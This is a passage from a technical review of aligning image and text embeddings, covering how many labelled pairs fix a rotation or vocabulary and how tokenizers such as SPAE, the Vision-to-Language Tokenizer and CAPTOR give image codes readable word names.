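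Generating new sentences doesn't solve the problem. Balestriero and LeCun trained a program on text alone to turn embeddings back into captions, then fed it rotated image embeddings. They scored the results with CIDEr, which measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with human captions of the same image. The score was 0.158 with a rotation found without pairs, 0.430 with one fitted on 30,000 pairs, and 0.028 with a random rotation. Because the program had learned to write captions, its sentences were probably about as fluent with the random rotation as with the other two.

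Yin and colleagues found that, without pairs to check against, the objective can be a misleading guide to whether a rotation is right. The objective measures how closely the matched images and texts fit together after the rotation. Among GeoWarP's failed runs, 48 were clearly better than chance, and in 44 of these ConsensusAlign's map had a better objective value, so the search had missed a better solution. Another 17 runs were close to chance, and ConsensusAlign's map had the better value in only two of them. In the other 15, a nearly useless map had a better value than a good one, so a more thorough search would not have helped. On radiology images and on molecules, the maps found without pairs were no better than chance, yet had better objective values than rotations fitted on true pairs.

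Yin and colleagues therefore propose checking, without using any true pairs, whether other models support the same matches. To check a map between one image model and one text model, they separately align each of the 12 combinations that include neither model. They average the 12 sets of similarity scores, derive one-to-one matches from the average, and calculate how often the map being checked gives an image the same text as these matches do.

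The test covered 161 maps, of which 124 were failures. Given a random successful map and a random failed one, the agreement check ranks the successful one higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the objective. The check also flagged the radiology and molecule maps, whose agreement with the others was close to random, apparently because the wrong maps there had different errors.

The check is better at ranking maps than at deciding whether a particular map is good enough. Yin and colleagues used true pairs from COCO to choose a cutoff that separated good from bad maps in a test on English and Chinese sentences, but the same cutoff rejected 13 of 20 successful maps on a combination of three other caption collections. The check would also miss a mistake that all the models share, such as a swap of dogs and cats if both groups had nearly the same similarities to everything else. Because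 it scores the map as a whole, a map that passes can still return false sentences for some photos, and the score doesn't identify which ones.

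## What a few labelled pairs can and cannot fix

A labelled pair is an image together with a correct text or label for it. How many pairs a system needs depends on how many wrong correspondences are still possible. For example, three words can be matched to dogs, cats and rivers in six ways. A photo of a dog labelled "dog" leaves two of these, and adding a photo of a cat labelled "cat" leaves only the correct one. If the only wrong correspondence left reverses the heights of dogs around 50 cm, so that a 35 cm dog is described as 65 cm, then one 35 cm dog labelled with its true height rules it out. A 50 cm dog would not, because both correspondences describe it correctly.

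### When one pair is enough

Shrestha and colleagues proved a theorem that generalizes the heights example. It concerns a smooth, reversible map that turns one list of numbers into another of the same length. The learner has unpaired samples of both kinds of list and one correct pair.

The main assumption is that for every input, there is a group of outputs that have only that input in common. Suppose the inputs are a dog's height, its brightness and its angle to the camera. The first output depends on height and brightness, the second on height and angle, and the third on brightness and angle. The first and second outputs then share only height, the first and third share only brightness, and the second and third share only angle. The assumption would fail if every output depended on every input.

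The learner considers all reversible maps $g$ that match the distributions and translate the labelled input $x^{(1)}$ into its partner $y^{(1)}$. Among these it picks the map with the sparsest dependence:

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\|J_g(x)\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x)\sim p_Y,\quad g(x^{(1)})=y^{(1)}$$

Here $J_g(x)$ is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. The theorem says that with probability one the result is the correct map. The proof has three steps:

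1. Earlier work on sparse maps implies that the chosen map can differ from the correct one in only two ways. It may put the inputs in a different order, and it may rescale each input separately.
2. Matching the distributions restricts the rescaling. A reversible function that turns one continuous distribution of numbers into another has to keep their order, sending the 10th percentile to the 10th, or reverse it, sending the 10th to the 90th. With three inputs, this leaves at most 6 × 2³ = 48 maps.
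3. The labelled pair eliminates the rest. A reversed scale agrees with the correct one at a single value, like the 50 cm dog, and a map that reorders the inputs agrees with the correct one only on a set of inputs with zero probability. A randomly drawn pair therefore exposes every wrong map.

The experiments mostly agree with the theorem. On artificial data with two numbers per item, one pair reduced the average error from 0.83 to 0.17. In a task that rotated handwritten digits by 90 degrees, one pair gave an error of 0.20, compared with 0.60 for CycleGAN and 0.35 for Shrestha and Fu's earlier method, which used the label of every digit. This task suits the theorem unusually well, though. A 90-degree rotation only moves pixels, so each output pixel depends on exactly one input pixel.

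Turning outline drawings of shoes into rotated photos took ten pairs. The perceived difference from the correct photos was 0.32, close to the 0.29 from the earlier method, which required labelling every image with a type of shoe. Shrestha and colleagues say the extra pairs were needed because real images meet the assumptions only approximately and training doesn't find the exact optimum. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a pair that is exactly right.

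It doesn't apply to a system that turns pictures into words. A small change in an embedding usually leaves the nearest word the same, so nearly every entry of $J_g$ is zero whether the map is good or bad, and counting the nonzero entries can't separate the two. The map also isn't reversible, because LQAE's 500-byte code can't give a different value to every picture that 196,608 colour values can describe. The dependence isn't sparse either, because LQAE's encoder mixes information from all the patches before it assigns words.

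The third step of the proof fails for a more basic reason. A wrong assignment of words can agree with the correct one on most images. If "cat", "river" and "dog" are the only words and are equally common, swapping "cat" and "river" leaves every photo of a dog correctly described, so a random labelled pair would miss the swap one time in three. With 50,000 equally common tokens, a random pair that gives one token's correct meaning would miss a swap of two tokens 99.996% of the time.

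### Pairs needed for a rotation

GeoWarP and similar methods look for a rotation between two sets of embeddings, which takes more than one pair but far fewer than a vocabulary would. Balestriero and LeCun prove that if the embeddings of images and texts differ only by a rotation in $k$ dimensions, $k$ pairs in general position determine it. "General position" means that none of the $k$ embeddings is a combination of the others. The rotation is the $R$ that minimises

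$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|u_i-R\,v_i\|^2$$

where $u_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th image and $v_i$ that of its text.

Suppose a photo has the two-dimensional embedding (1, 0) and its caption has (0, 1). A quarter turn takes the caption to the photo, but so does a reflection across the diagonal, so it takes a second pair to decide between them. In 768 dimensions, the map from captions to photos has roughly 295,000 adjustable numbers. The first pair fixes 767 of them, the second fixes 766 more, and so on. The last pair only settles whether the map includes a reflection.

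The averages and covariances of unpaired data can't supply this information. The theorem assumes embeddings that average zero, vary equally in all directions and have no correlations between directions. Any rotation of the embeddings preserves these properties, so they can't be used to identify the right rotation.

Real embeddings differ by more than a rotation, and more pairs help average out the mismatch. With about 1,000 pairs, the best of Balestriero and LeCun's text encoders ranked the right caption first for 34.9% of 1,000 test photos. With 30,000 pairs, the figure rose to 46.4%, even though the rotation had no more adjustable numbers.

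### Pairs needed for a vocabulary

Someone making a glossary for LQAE's codes might see parts of dogs in the patches that received the token "Nicholson" and write "Nicholson = dog". If the embeddings had only been rotated, each such pair would help to place all the other tokens, because a rotation moves all the embeddings together. But if the tokens' meanings are unrelated, learning that "Nicholson" means "dog" reveals almost nothing about "Jarrett".

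A vocabulary of 50,000 unrelated tokens with one meaning each therefore needs 49,999 labels, and the last meaning follows by elimination. That is the best case, in which the person can choose which token to label next. If they label tokens as they happen to turn up, many labels will repeat what is already known. With $K$ equally common tokens, the expected number of labels before every token has turned up is about

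$$K(\ln K+0.58)$$

or roughly 570,000 for $K$ = 50,000. Covering half of the tokens takes about 35,000 labels, and covering 90% takes about 115,000.

A partial glossary could still be useful if some tokens occur much more often than others. In English, the hundredth most common word occurs very roughly a hundredth as often as the most common one. If token use followed that pattern, labels for the 1,000 most common tokens would cover about two thirds of all occurrences. Fewer labels could also be enough if tokens with similar embeddings had related meanings, so that "Nicholson = dog" made it likely that a neighbouring surname stood for another animal. This is plausible because LQAE tends to give similar patches neighbouring tokens, but it would have to be tested.

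All these numbers are based on the assumption that each token has one meaning by itself. If "Nicholson" marks both a dog on a lawn and a cushion on a sofa, one label per token is not enough.

Ordinary captions wouldn't show what each token means, because a caption describes the whole image. Given the caption "brown dog on grass", any of the image's 256 tokens could stand for the dog, the colour or the grass, or for something the caption doesn't mention. If each token can mean "brown", "dog", "grass" or none of these, there are $4^{256}$ possible assignments of meanings, a number with 155 digits.

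Many captions together are more informative. Suppose one token always marks dogs, and each of the other 255 tokens in the first dog photo's code has a 10% chance of recurring in any other code. A second captioned dog photo leaves about 26 wrong candidates for the dog token, a third leaves two or three, and a fifth probably leaves none. This works only if the other tokens recur independently. A token for grass would recur in many dog photos and could be mistaken for the dog token until the collection included enough photos of dogs indoors. The method would also fail if the encoder used different tokens for different dogs.

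### Adding pairs to GeoWarP

The experiments with few pairs have used continuous embeddings, where each pair can help place the rest. Schnaus and colleagues gave GeoWarP between 0 and 1,000 pairs of COCO photos and captions. GeoWarP uses the pairs first to match clusters and later to compute the rotation, where the pairs together get about as much weight as all the matches it has estimated.

With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's FOSCTTM was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best of seven methods that need pairs. The advantage shrank to 5.4 times at 50 pairs and 3.2 times at 100. At 1,000 pairs, a plain rotation fitted to the pairs did nearly as well as GeoWarP. The seven methods needed between 100 and 500 pairs to do as well as GeoWarP did with none, except for SUE, which fell short even with 1,000.

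One would expect this if the unpaired data had already determined most of the rotation. Twenty pairs are far too few to determine a plain rotation in hundreds of dimensions, but GeoWarP uses them only to correct a map that is already roughly right.

GeoWarP's head start is probably larger here than usual because the test used DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, which it aligns particularly well without pairs. With a weaker start, the first 20 pairs would have more to correct.

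### Comparing everything with the known pairs

*Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (Kordes and Dorent, 2026) uses the pairs as reference points. Suppose three labelled pairs show a dog, a cat and a river. In the image model, a new photo of a wolf has similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to the labelled photos. In the language model, a sentence about a wolf has similarities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 to the labelled texts. These two lists can be compared directly, even though the models' embeddings can't. The paper's method, AnchorDOT, uses lists of 100 to 500 similarities.

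Matching each image to the text with the most similar list works poorly because a few texts are the best match for a great many images. AnchorDOT instead matches all the images and texts together using optimal transport, which gives every text the same total share of the matches. On held-out Flickr30k photos, this put the right caption among the top ten of 400 for 80% of the photos, compared with 67% for picking the most similar list. AnchorDOT then trains two small networks to reproduce the matches ("distillation"), so it can handle new images without repeating the calculation.

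Kordes and Dorent compared several methods with 500 pairs each. ASIF also compares lists of similarities, but picks the nearest match. SUE gives each collection new coordinates based on which items are close together, then uses the pairs to join the two sets. The table shows how often each method ranked the right text first among 400.

| Method | Flickr30k photos | COCO photos | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
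| SUE | 7.8% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| ASIF | 10.4% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| AnchorDOT's networks, trained on the pairs alone | 22.1% | 14.6% | 16.1% |
| SOTAlign | 35.6% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| AnchorDOT | 36.6% | 29.1% | 22.1% |

AnchorDOT and SOTAlign are effectively tied on photos. Compared with the third row, using unpaired data raised the success rate by about two thirds on Flickr30k and doubled it on COCO, but this benefit disappeared at around 8,000 pairs. Results were the same whether or not the unpaired texts included the unpaired images' own captions, so the method doesn't seem to depend on hidden pairs.

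Giving every text an equal share forces some wrong matches if the photos and texts cover their subjects in different proportions. Kordes and Dorent acknowledge that their method assumes equal proportions.

Kordes and Dorent also tried three methods that use no pairs. All three did little better than chance, and they concluded that separately trained image and text models don't share enough structure to be aligned without supervision. GeoWarP's results show that this conclusion is too general. But Kordes and Dorent used about 29,000 unpaired items and rather small models, so their failures fit with Yin and colleagues' finding that GeoWarP itself failed on smaller caption collections. In such cases, a usable map may depend on having a few hundred pairs.

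### More pairs or better captions

*SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) first fits a simple linear map to the labelled pairs. It then trains a more flexible pair of maps on those pairs and up to a million unpaired images and texts, with a penalty for departing too far from the matches that the first map suggests.

With 10,000 pairs, SOTAlign ranked a correct caption first for 34.1% of COCO photos. A standard method that used only the pairs reached 27.4% with 10,000 pairs and 45.5% with a million. Overall, SOTAlign needed about a quarter as many pairs as the standard method for the same result. But it failed with 100 pairs. SOTAlign learns its first map between embeddings from the pairs alone, and everything it learns from unpaired data builds on that map. The embeddings have far more than 100 dimensions, so 100 pairs can't determine the map.

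The quality of the captions mattered as much as the unpaired data. When Roschmann and colleagues replaced the 10,000 noisy web captions with computer-generated ones, the standard method's score rose to 37.2% without any unpaired data, higher than SOTAlign's score with the web captions and a million extra images and texts. SOTAlign did better at sorting ImageNet photos into categories, scoring 46.1% against 36.2% for the standard method with the better captions. Depending on the task, someone with a fixed labelling budget may therefore gain more from careful captions than from additional ones.

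### Categories the pairs don't cover

In *With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You*, Gröger, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe STRUCTURE, a method that adds a training penalty when items that were close in a model's original embeddings move apart or distant ones move together. They also align the two layers whose neighbourhoods agree best, whereas earlier methods used the last layers.

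This combination needed about 1/23 as many pairs as the usual approach to reach the same accuracy on two tasks. The researchers trained it on 80,000 COCO pairs and on as few as 1,000. With 1,000 pairs, it still clearly beat the usual approach.

But even with all 80,000 pairs, accuracy on a collection of cat and dog breeds was only about 15%. Gröger and colleagues attribute this to the difference between COCO's everyday scenes and the more specialised test photos. Pairs labelled "dog" show where dogs are in the embeddings, but not which part of that region belongs to which breed.

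A few labels for the right categories greatly improved accuracy. On a collection of flowers, three labelled photos per species raised it from about 24% to over 95%, above CLIP's 93%. Matching CLIP on ImageNet took 17 labelled photos per category, or 17,000 in total across its 1,000 categories. The number of labels needed grows with the number of names that need fixing, much as it does for a glossary of tokens.

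### Seed dictionaries in word translation

Translation researchers argued about the value of a few labelled pairs years before this work on images. By 2018, they could rotate the word embeddings of one language onto those of another without using any translated words, which raised the question of whether dictionaries were still necessary.

Anders Søgaard, Sebastian Ruder and Ivan Vulić tested the approach in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018). It did much worse on some languages whose words take many different endings, and when the texts in the two languages came from different fields. Treating words spelled the same in both languages as translations made it more reliable and required no labelling.

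*Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (Vulić et al., 2019) compared methods on 210 language pairs. The fully unsupervised methods translated nothing correctly for 87 of them. Where they worked, they never beat the same procedure started from a seed dictionary of 500 to 1,000 translated words. This is a strong argument for collecting a few hundred labelled pairs whenever possible, although dictionaries are hardest to find for the languages where unsupervised methods fail most.

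The trick of treating identical spellings as labelled pairs does not work well for LQAE. Nothing in LQAE's training ties its token "dog" to dogs, even though the token is spelled like the English word, so using such matches would add wrong pairs to the data.

### Captions from one linear map

Balestriero and LeCun show how far a rotation fitted on pairs can go towards readable text. They built an image captioner in which the only part fitted on pairs is one linear map:

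1. They train a language model on text alone to reconstruct a caption from its embedding, after adding random noise to the embedding.
2. They use 30,000 photos with captions from Flickr30k to fit a linear map from image embeddings to text embeddings. The map is a rotation, apart from the fact that the two kinds of embedding differ in length.
3. For a new photo, they compute the image embedding, apply the map and have the language model write 32 captions. The system outputs the one that agrees best with the others.

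The noise is needed because the map is imprecise. After the rotation, a photo and its caption have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees. A language model trained only on exact caption embeddings would not have learned to handle such inputs. Balestriero and LeCun therefore chose the amount of noise that makes the training embeddings equally inaccurate.

The system's CIDEr score on COCO was 0.838. CIDEr measures how much a caption overlaps with human captions of the same image by counting the single words and the sequences of two, three and four words that they share. It gives more weight to rare words. If human captions mention a surfboard for 100 of 5,000 images, the word gets a weight of ln 50 ≈ 3.9, while a word used for nearly every image gets almost none. CIDEr then computes the cosine similarity between the weighted counts and averages it over the human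 captions and the four sequence lengths. The usual version also penalises differences in caption length and multiplies the result by ten, so scores can exceed 1, and 0.838 does not mean that 84% of the captions are right.

This is still a good result for so few labelled pairs. A simpler version of the captioner scored 0.668, compared with 0.038 when it used a random rotation and 0.169 when it looked up the nearest existing caption. Two earlier systems that trained only on text scored 0.918 and 0.912, but they relied on CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images.

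Restricting the map to a rotation helped it carry over to new photos. In one comparison, a linear map without this restriction did slightly better on Flickr30k (0.531 against 0.504) but much worse on COCO (0.635 against 0.802). The unrestricted map has more free parameters, so it could fit peculiarities of the 30,000 pairs.

The method relied on more than the 30,000 pairs, because its text encoder had already learned from groups of texts about the same images, many of them written by a captioning program.

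CIDEr is also an imperfect measure of whether a caption is readable and true. One of the sample captions reads "A little kid eating a chocolate donut", where a person had written "A little girl is eating a chocolate doughnut". Both describe the same scene, but "kid" and "donut" add nothing to the CIDEr score. A caption that adds a car that isn't there can keep most of its score if the rest matches.

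### Details that more pairs don't restore

Schnaus and colleagues also ran the alignment in the other direction, from captions to generated images. Without pairs, the images usually showed the right general kind of object and scene but often lacked details. Adding up to 100 pairs made individual objects and parts of the scene more accurate. Kordes and Dorent generated faces from captions with their own method. Hair colour, glasses and apparent age were generally correct, but a caption that mentioned a hat tended to produce only a vague outline above the head.

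Some of this would improve with more pairs or a better image generator, but some of it would not. An encoder uses part of its embedding for things that the other kind of data doesn't contain, such as the camera angle of a photo or the wording of a caption. No rotation can match those parts. For embeddings of $k$ numbers that average zero, vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated, Balestriero and LeCun prove that the average squared distance after the best rotation is at least

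$$2k\,(1-\rho)$$

where $\rho$ measures how much of the embedding the scene itself explains, taken from whichever encoder has the lower value. If $\rho$ is 1, the bound is zero.

For the 32 most prominent directions of text encoders trained on Flickr30k captions, the estimated $\rho$ was 0.80 for an encoder trained on different captions of the same photo and 0.61 for one trained to predict the next word. The lower bounds on the distance are 12.6 and 25.1 respectively, on a scale where unrelated embeddings would score 64. The measured distances from DINOv2 were 33.5 and 40.3. More pairs can bring a map closer to the best rotation, but only a different encoder would change the bound.

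The limited agreement between image and text embeddings tends to be in the broadest distinctions. With one of the text encoders tested, the correlation between the two was 0.70 along the most prominent direction and only about 0.1 by the 60th. Fine details probably depend mostly on the later directions, where the embeddings share little that a labelled pair could connect.

Labelled pairs also can't recover information that the encoder has discarded. If two photos have the same embedding, every map gives them the same description. Vector quantization routinely causes such losses. In the example with invented numbers, a dog's ear and a nearby patch of fur both became "Nicholson". Even if a label establishes that "Nicholson" means "dog", the reader still can't tell which of the two patches was the ear.

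## Image tokenizers that get their words from captioned data

To make a code readable, researchers can train a tokenizer on images alone and use CLIP to check whether its words fit each picture. CLIP learned which texts fit which pictures from captioned images, so the correspondence still comes indirectly from captions. SPAE and the Vision-to-Language Tokenizer both combine this guidance with a codebook of real words. LQAE had tried such a codebook without captions.

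### SPAE's pyramid of words

The Semantic Pyramid AutoEncoder (SPAE), by Yu and colleagues, encodes a 128-by-128-pixel image as six layers of words from PaLM 2's vocabulary. The layers have 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 256 words, 597 in total, and a user can stop after any layer. The first few words are meant to name the subject, and the later ones add the detail the decoder needs.

CLIP helps to choose the words in the first five layers. It gives each word $k$ a similarity $s'(I,k)$ to the image $I$, which Yu and colleagues rescale so that the worst word gets 0 and the best gets 1:

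$$s(I,k)=\frac{s'(I,k)-\min_j s'(I,j)}{\max_j s'(I,j)-\min_j s'(I,j)}$$

A word is a candidate for the first layer if it scores at least 0.98. For the next four layers, the threshold falls to 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Training picks a candidate $c$ at random and adds the loss

$$-\log\frac{\exp(-\|z-e(c)\|^2)}{\sum_k\exp(-\|z-e(k)\|^2)}$$

where $z$ is the encoder's output and $e(k)$ the embedding of word $k$. The loss is low if $z$ is much closer to the candidate than to the other words. In the invented codebook of four words, the dog's ear at (0.6, 0.5) became "Nicholson". If CLIP's candidate is "dog", the loss at that point is 1.36, and it falls to 1.03 if the encoder moves the ear to (0.9, 0.2), where "dog" is.

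This guidance has two weaknesses. Because of the rescaling, some word always gets the top score, even if no word in the vocabulary fits the picture. CLIP also compares each word with the whole picture, so all positions in a layer share the same candidate words, and the loss doesn't push "dog" towards the patches that show the dog.

Reconstruction can favor words that don't describe the picture. The decoder receives the average embedding of all the words at a position, and SPAE picks each new word to correct the error left by the earlier ones. Suppose the first word for the ear is "dog". To bring the average to the ear's value of (0.6, 0.5), the second word should be at (0.3, 0.8), and the nearest word is "river", at (0.1, 0.8). The average of "dog" and "river" is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.01 from the ear, compared with 0.18 for "dog" alone. So "river" is a good second word for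 the decoder even if there is no river in the picture. CLIP's guidance discourages such choices in the first five layers, but not among the 256 words of the sixth.

Yu and colleagues' examples are much easier to read than LQAE's. For a photo of an espresso machine, the upper layers include "presso", "blender", "stove" and "pouring". They also include "Thermo", which Yu and colleagues link to a thermometer in the top left of the photo. A reader could probably guess the subject. But the vocabulary also contains fragments and words from many languages, such as Dutch "koffie" and Danish "kaffe", and Yu and colleagues warn that the codes occasionally include slang or words with inappropriate connotations.

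Their other evidence of readability is a CLIP score, which measures how well the words fit the picture according to CLIP. This evidence is partly circular, since CLIP also guided the training. They don't report how often people can identify a picture from its words.

### Fewer words to name, more words to rebuild

Yu and colleagues measured how accuracy and reconstruction quality change as a user adds layers. The accuracy in the table is for a frozen PaLM 2 on the earlier test with five categories and one labelled example of each. Lower FID means better reconstruction.

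| Words used | CLIP score | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1879 | 52.0% | – |
| 5 | 0.1868 | 64.2% | – |
| 21 | 0.1815 | 65.1% | – |
| 85 | 0.1711 | 58.5% | – |
| 341 | 0.1604 | 46.3% | 9.49 |
| 597 | 0.1577 | – | 4.41 |

A word codebook without CLIP's guidance had a CLIP score of 0.1464. The full 597-word code therefore keeps only about a quarter of the first word's advantage over unguided words. The best code for classification has 21 words. An ordinary tokenizer with 256 learned codes rebuilds pictures better than SPAE does with 341 words (FID 5.48).

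Changing the loss produced the same conflict. One of SPAE's reconstruction terms compares the image with its reconstruction using another trained network's features. Removing this term raised accuracy with 21 words from 65.1% to 69.5% and raised the full code's CLIP score to 0.1994, but worsened FID from 4.41 to 40.47.

The two aims don't always conflict. When Yu and colleagues added CLIP's guidance to a single layer of 256 words, FID improved from 7.44 to 5.17. But the CLIP score rose only from 0.1464 to 0.1518, so the words fit the picture only slightly better. The conflict appears when the words have to fit more closely.

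PaLM 2 also wrote captions from SPAE's words after being shown ten examples. For one picture, it described a man standing on a rock in a river when given one word, a man holding a small dog when given 21, and a teddy bear on a bed when given 85. The three captions were equally fluent. Yu and colleagues say that reasonable captions start at about 85 words and that complex scenes may need all 597. A language model can evidently use words that don't help a person much.

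The frozen model could also generate pictures by writing words for SPAE's decoder. Given 50 handwritten digits as examples, PaLM 2 responded to "an image of 1+7" with words that the decoder turned into an 8. With larger pictures, Yu and colleagues got it to repair damaged ones but not to generate new ones.

### Separate words for describing and rebuilding

Zhu and colleagues' Vision-to-Language Tokenizer avoids much of this conflict by using different words to rebuild a picture and to describe it. Each picture gets 256 "local" tokens for rebuilding and, in most of their tests, 5 or 21 "global" tokens for describing.

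Because LLaMA 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens consists largely of fragments, Zhu and colleagues joined two or three tokens into longer items such as "computerdesks". Most combinations are meaningless, so they used CLIP to select the five items that best matched each picture in a large collection such as ImageNet, and kept every item selected at least once. This left 11,908 items.

To describe a new picture, the system picks the items whose CLIP embeddings are closest to CLIP's embedding of the picture. Training doesn't change any of these embeddings, so the global tokens are the tags that CLIP would choose from a fixed list.

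These tags are readable. Zhu and colleagues show the top four tags for each of six random pictures. One picture's tags include "flavoredcoffee" and "lungo", and another's include "glazedpot", "ceramist" and "mug". Some tags require special knowledge to understand, such as "Cetonia", a genus of beetles.

The local tokens, by contrast, come from LLaMA 2's original vocabulary. CLIP's text encoder supplies the words' embeddings, but a trainable layer then adjusts them to suit the images. The loss rewards only accurate reconstruction of the image, and has no term for how well a word fits its patch. A person therefore has no more reason to trust these words than to trust LQAE's.

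The next table compares the systems on classification from a few labelled examples, averaged over seven versions of the task. In one version, the prompt doesn't list the possible answers, which lowers all the averages.

| System | Words per picture | Language model | Two categories | Five categories | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQAE | 256 | GPT-3.5 | 54.0% | 29.0% | – |
| SPAE | 5 | GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 53.9% | – |
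| SPAE | 21 | PaLM 2 | 79.0% | 61.9% | 0.1815 |
| Vision-to-Language | 5 | LLaMA 2 (70B) | 83.9% | 81.5% | 0.2576 |
| Vision-to-Language | 21 | LLaMA 2 (70B) | 86.7% | 83.5% | 0.2427 |

With the same language model, five words from SPAE are far more useful than 256 tokens from LQAE. The Vision-to-Language Tokenizer does better still with LLaMA 2 than SPAE does with PaLM 2, which Zhu and colleagues put at almost five times the size. Its lead on five categories may be partly due to its vocabulary, because Zhu and colleagues filtered the vocabulary with photos from ImageNet, which is also the source of the test categories. Its higher CLIP score is almost guaranteed because it uses CLIP to choose its words. The evidence of readability for both tokenizers consists of examples and CLIP scores.

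The reconstruction results show that the decoder gets nearly everything it needs from tokens that people can't read. With only the 256 unreadable local tokens, FID was 3.41. Adding 21 readable global tokens and a decoder that uses them lowered FID to 2.88, but a measure of pixel accuracy got slightly worse, falling from 23.56 to 23.25 decibels.

In the tests where LLaMA 2 repaired damaged pictures, Zhu and colleagues followed SPAE in putting ten copies of the picture's own tokens in the prompt, each with 23% to 50% of its tokens replaced at random. On average, the right token for each position therefore appears in about six of the ten copies, so the language model can do well just by continuing a pattern.

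### What became of word codebooks

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *LG-VQ* that systems which turn images into a language model's words "have difficulty assigning correct semantic words to images". They don't measure how many words are wrong. The objection is fair for SPAE's last layer and for the local tokens, since the training doesn't require those words to be correct. It seems too strong for SPAE's first few words and for the global tokens, most of which fit their pictures in the published examples. Settling this would require showing people the pictures and counting the correct words.

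Liang and colleagues' own solution uses a learned codebook of 1,024 entries that have no names, so a person can't read the codes. Captions shape the codebook during training through three loss terms. One matches the whole code to CLIP's embedding of the caption, another trains the code to help fill in missing caption words, and a third makes the similarities between codes resemble those between words. On COCO, this lowered the FID of a standard tokenizer from 14.45 to 10.72. On bird photos, a network using the codes and the rest of the caption filled in a missing word correctly 83.7% of the time.

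Most later systems take a similar approach. *V2Flow* (2025) represents each visual token as a weighted mixture of all the words in a language model's vocabulary, then replaces the mixture with the nearest entry in a separate visual codebook. *Vision as a Dialect*, which shares an author with SPAE, starts from the embeddings of 65,536 tokens in Qwen2.5's vocabulary and trains a linear map that adapts them to images. Each visual code therefore comes from a particular text token, but the language model receives it as a new symbol with a number from 0 to 65,535. Starting from word embeddings rather than random ones raised the combined score on image understanding from 91.1 to 92.9. In these systems, the words are a useful starting point for the model and aren't meant for people to read.

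In this literature, "word-like" and "readable" have also come to mean suitable for a model. The tokens in *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) are each meant to stand for one visual concept, but their training rewards only what helps a language model predict text. *VoT* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for failing to preserve visual information while making tokens "semantically readable", by which it means readable by a vision-language model. *PyraTok* (2026), a video tokenizer, keeps SPAE's pyramid, and removing the alignment between its codebook and text hurt results more than any other change to the codebook's training.

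Other current models use image tokenizers trained without text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model for text and images, appends 131,072 visual codes to its text vocabulary. Its image tokenizer turns a 512 by 512 pixel picture into 1,024 codes. The tokenizer learned only to reconstruct pixels, so the language model has to learn what the codes mean.

*Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same tokenizer, one trained with an extra loss that matches images to captions. The extra loss made reconstruction worse, raising FID from 1.86 to 2.23. But a language model trained on that version's codes answered 61.3% of questions about pictures correctly, compared with 57.2% for the other version, and generated slightly better pictures. Liang and colleagues found instead that captions improved reconstruction,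 possibly because their tokenizers were weaker to begin with.

Caption prediction improved mostly for the names of objects. Li and colleagues also measured the pointwise mutual information between codes and words, which is the logarithm of how many times more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If a code occurs in 5% of images and "dog" in 10% of captions, they would occur together by chance in 0.5% of cases. If they occur together in 2%, the value is log 4, or about 1.39. The average for object names was higher with the extra loss, so even a code without a name can have a fairly reliable connection to a word.

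### Naming the codes afterwards

Yoshai and Shaked (2026), in *CAPTOR*, use such connections to name codes without changing them. CAPTOR starts with an image encoder that learned without text, such as DINOv2, and sorts the patch embeddings of 15,000 captioned COCO photos into 640 clusters. Each cluster is a code, and each patch gets the code of the nearest cluster centre. CAPTOR then counts which caption words go with which codes. The score of a term $t$ for code $k$ is

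$$\text{score}(t,k)=\frac{a_{t,k}-b_{t,k}}{\delta_k}$$

where $a_{t,k}$ is the average share of patches that have the code in images whose captions mention the term, $b_{t,k}$ is the average share in the other images, and $\delta_k$ is the standard deviation of the shares over all images.

Suppose a code covers 30% of a photo captioned "dog on grass", 20% of one captioned "dog on a sofa" and 10% of one captioned "dog chasing a cat". It doesn't occur in the photos captioned "cat on a sofa", "river at dusk" and "cup of coffee". The standard deviation of these six shares is 0.115.

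| Term | Mean share if mentioned | Mean share otherwise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 0.30 | 0.06 | 2.08 |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.73 |
| sofa | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| cat | 0.05 | 0.125 | −0.65 |

The code marks dogs, but "grass" scores highest because its score depends on a single photo. Rare terms often get high scores by luck. To correct for this, CAPTOR reassigns each term to random images 200 times, keeping the number of mentions the same, and records the term's largest score over all codes each time. It then divides the real scores by the 95th percentile of these maxima. In the example, random reassignment would produce a score as extreme as the real one 17% of the time for "grass" and 10% for "dog", so six photos are too few to name the code.

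On real data too, the correction changes which word scores higher. "Handbag" occurs in only 34 of the 15,000 captions and has a top score of 3.57, while "person" occurs in 46.5% of them and has a top score of 0.63. But the random scores reach 1.85 for "handbag" and only 0.06 for "person". Dividing each word's top score by its highest random score gives 10.5 for "person" and 1.9 for "handbag".

Yoshai and Shaked acknowledge that counting how often words appear with image regions goes back to 1999. Their main additions are this correction and modern encoders.

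### How often the names are right

Yoshai and Shaked smoothed the scores across similar patches, gave each patch the term with the highest score, and compared the resulting labels with object outlines drawn by people. They measured the match with mean intersection over union, which is the area where the label and the outline overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over terms. A perfect score is 1. The table shows the best score they report for each rival method, including Talk2DINO, which used 83,000 captioned photos to learn to connect CLIP's text embeddings to DINOv2.

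| Test | CAPTOR | Best method using CLIP without further training | Talk2DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, clear object patches | 0.565 | 0.502 | 0.588 |
| Pascal VOC, clear object patches | 0.829 | 0.801 | 0.850 |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | 0.559 | 0.475 | 0.570 |
| COCO-Object, whole images | 0.350 | 0.373 | 0.448 |

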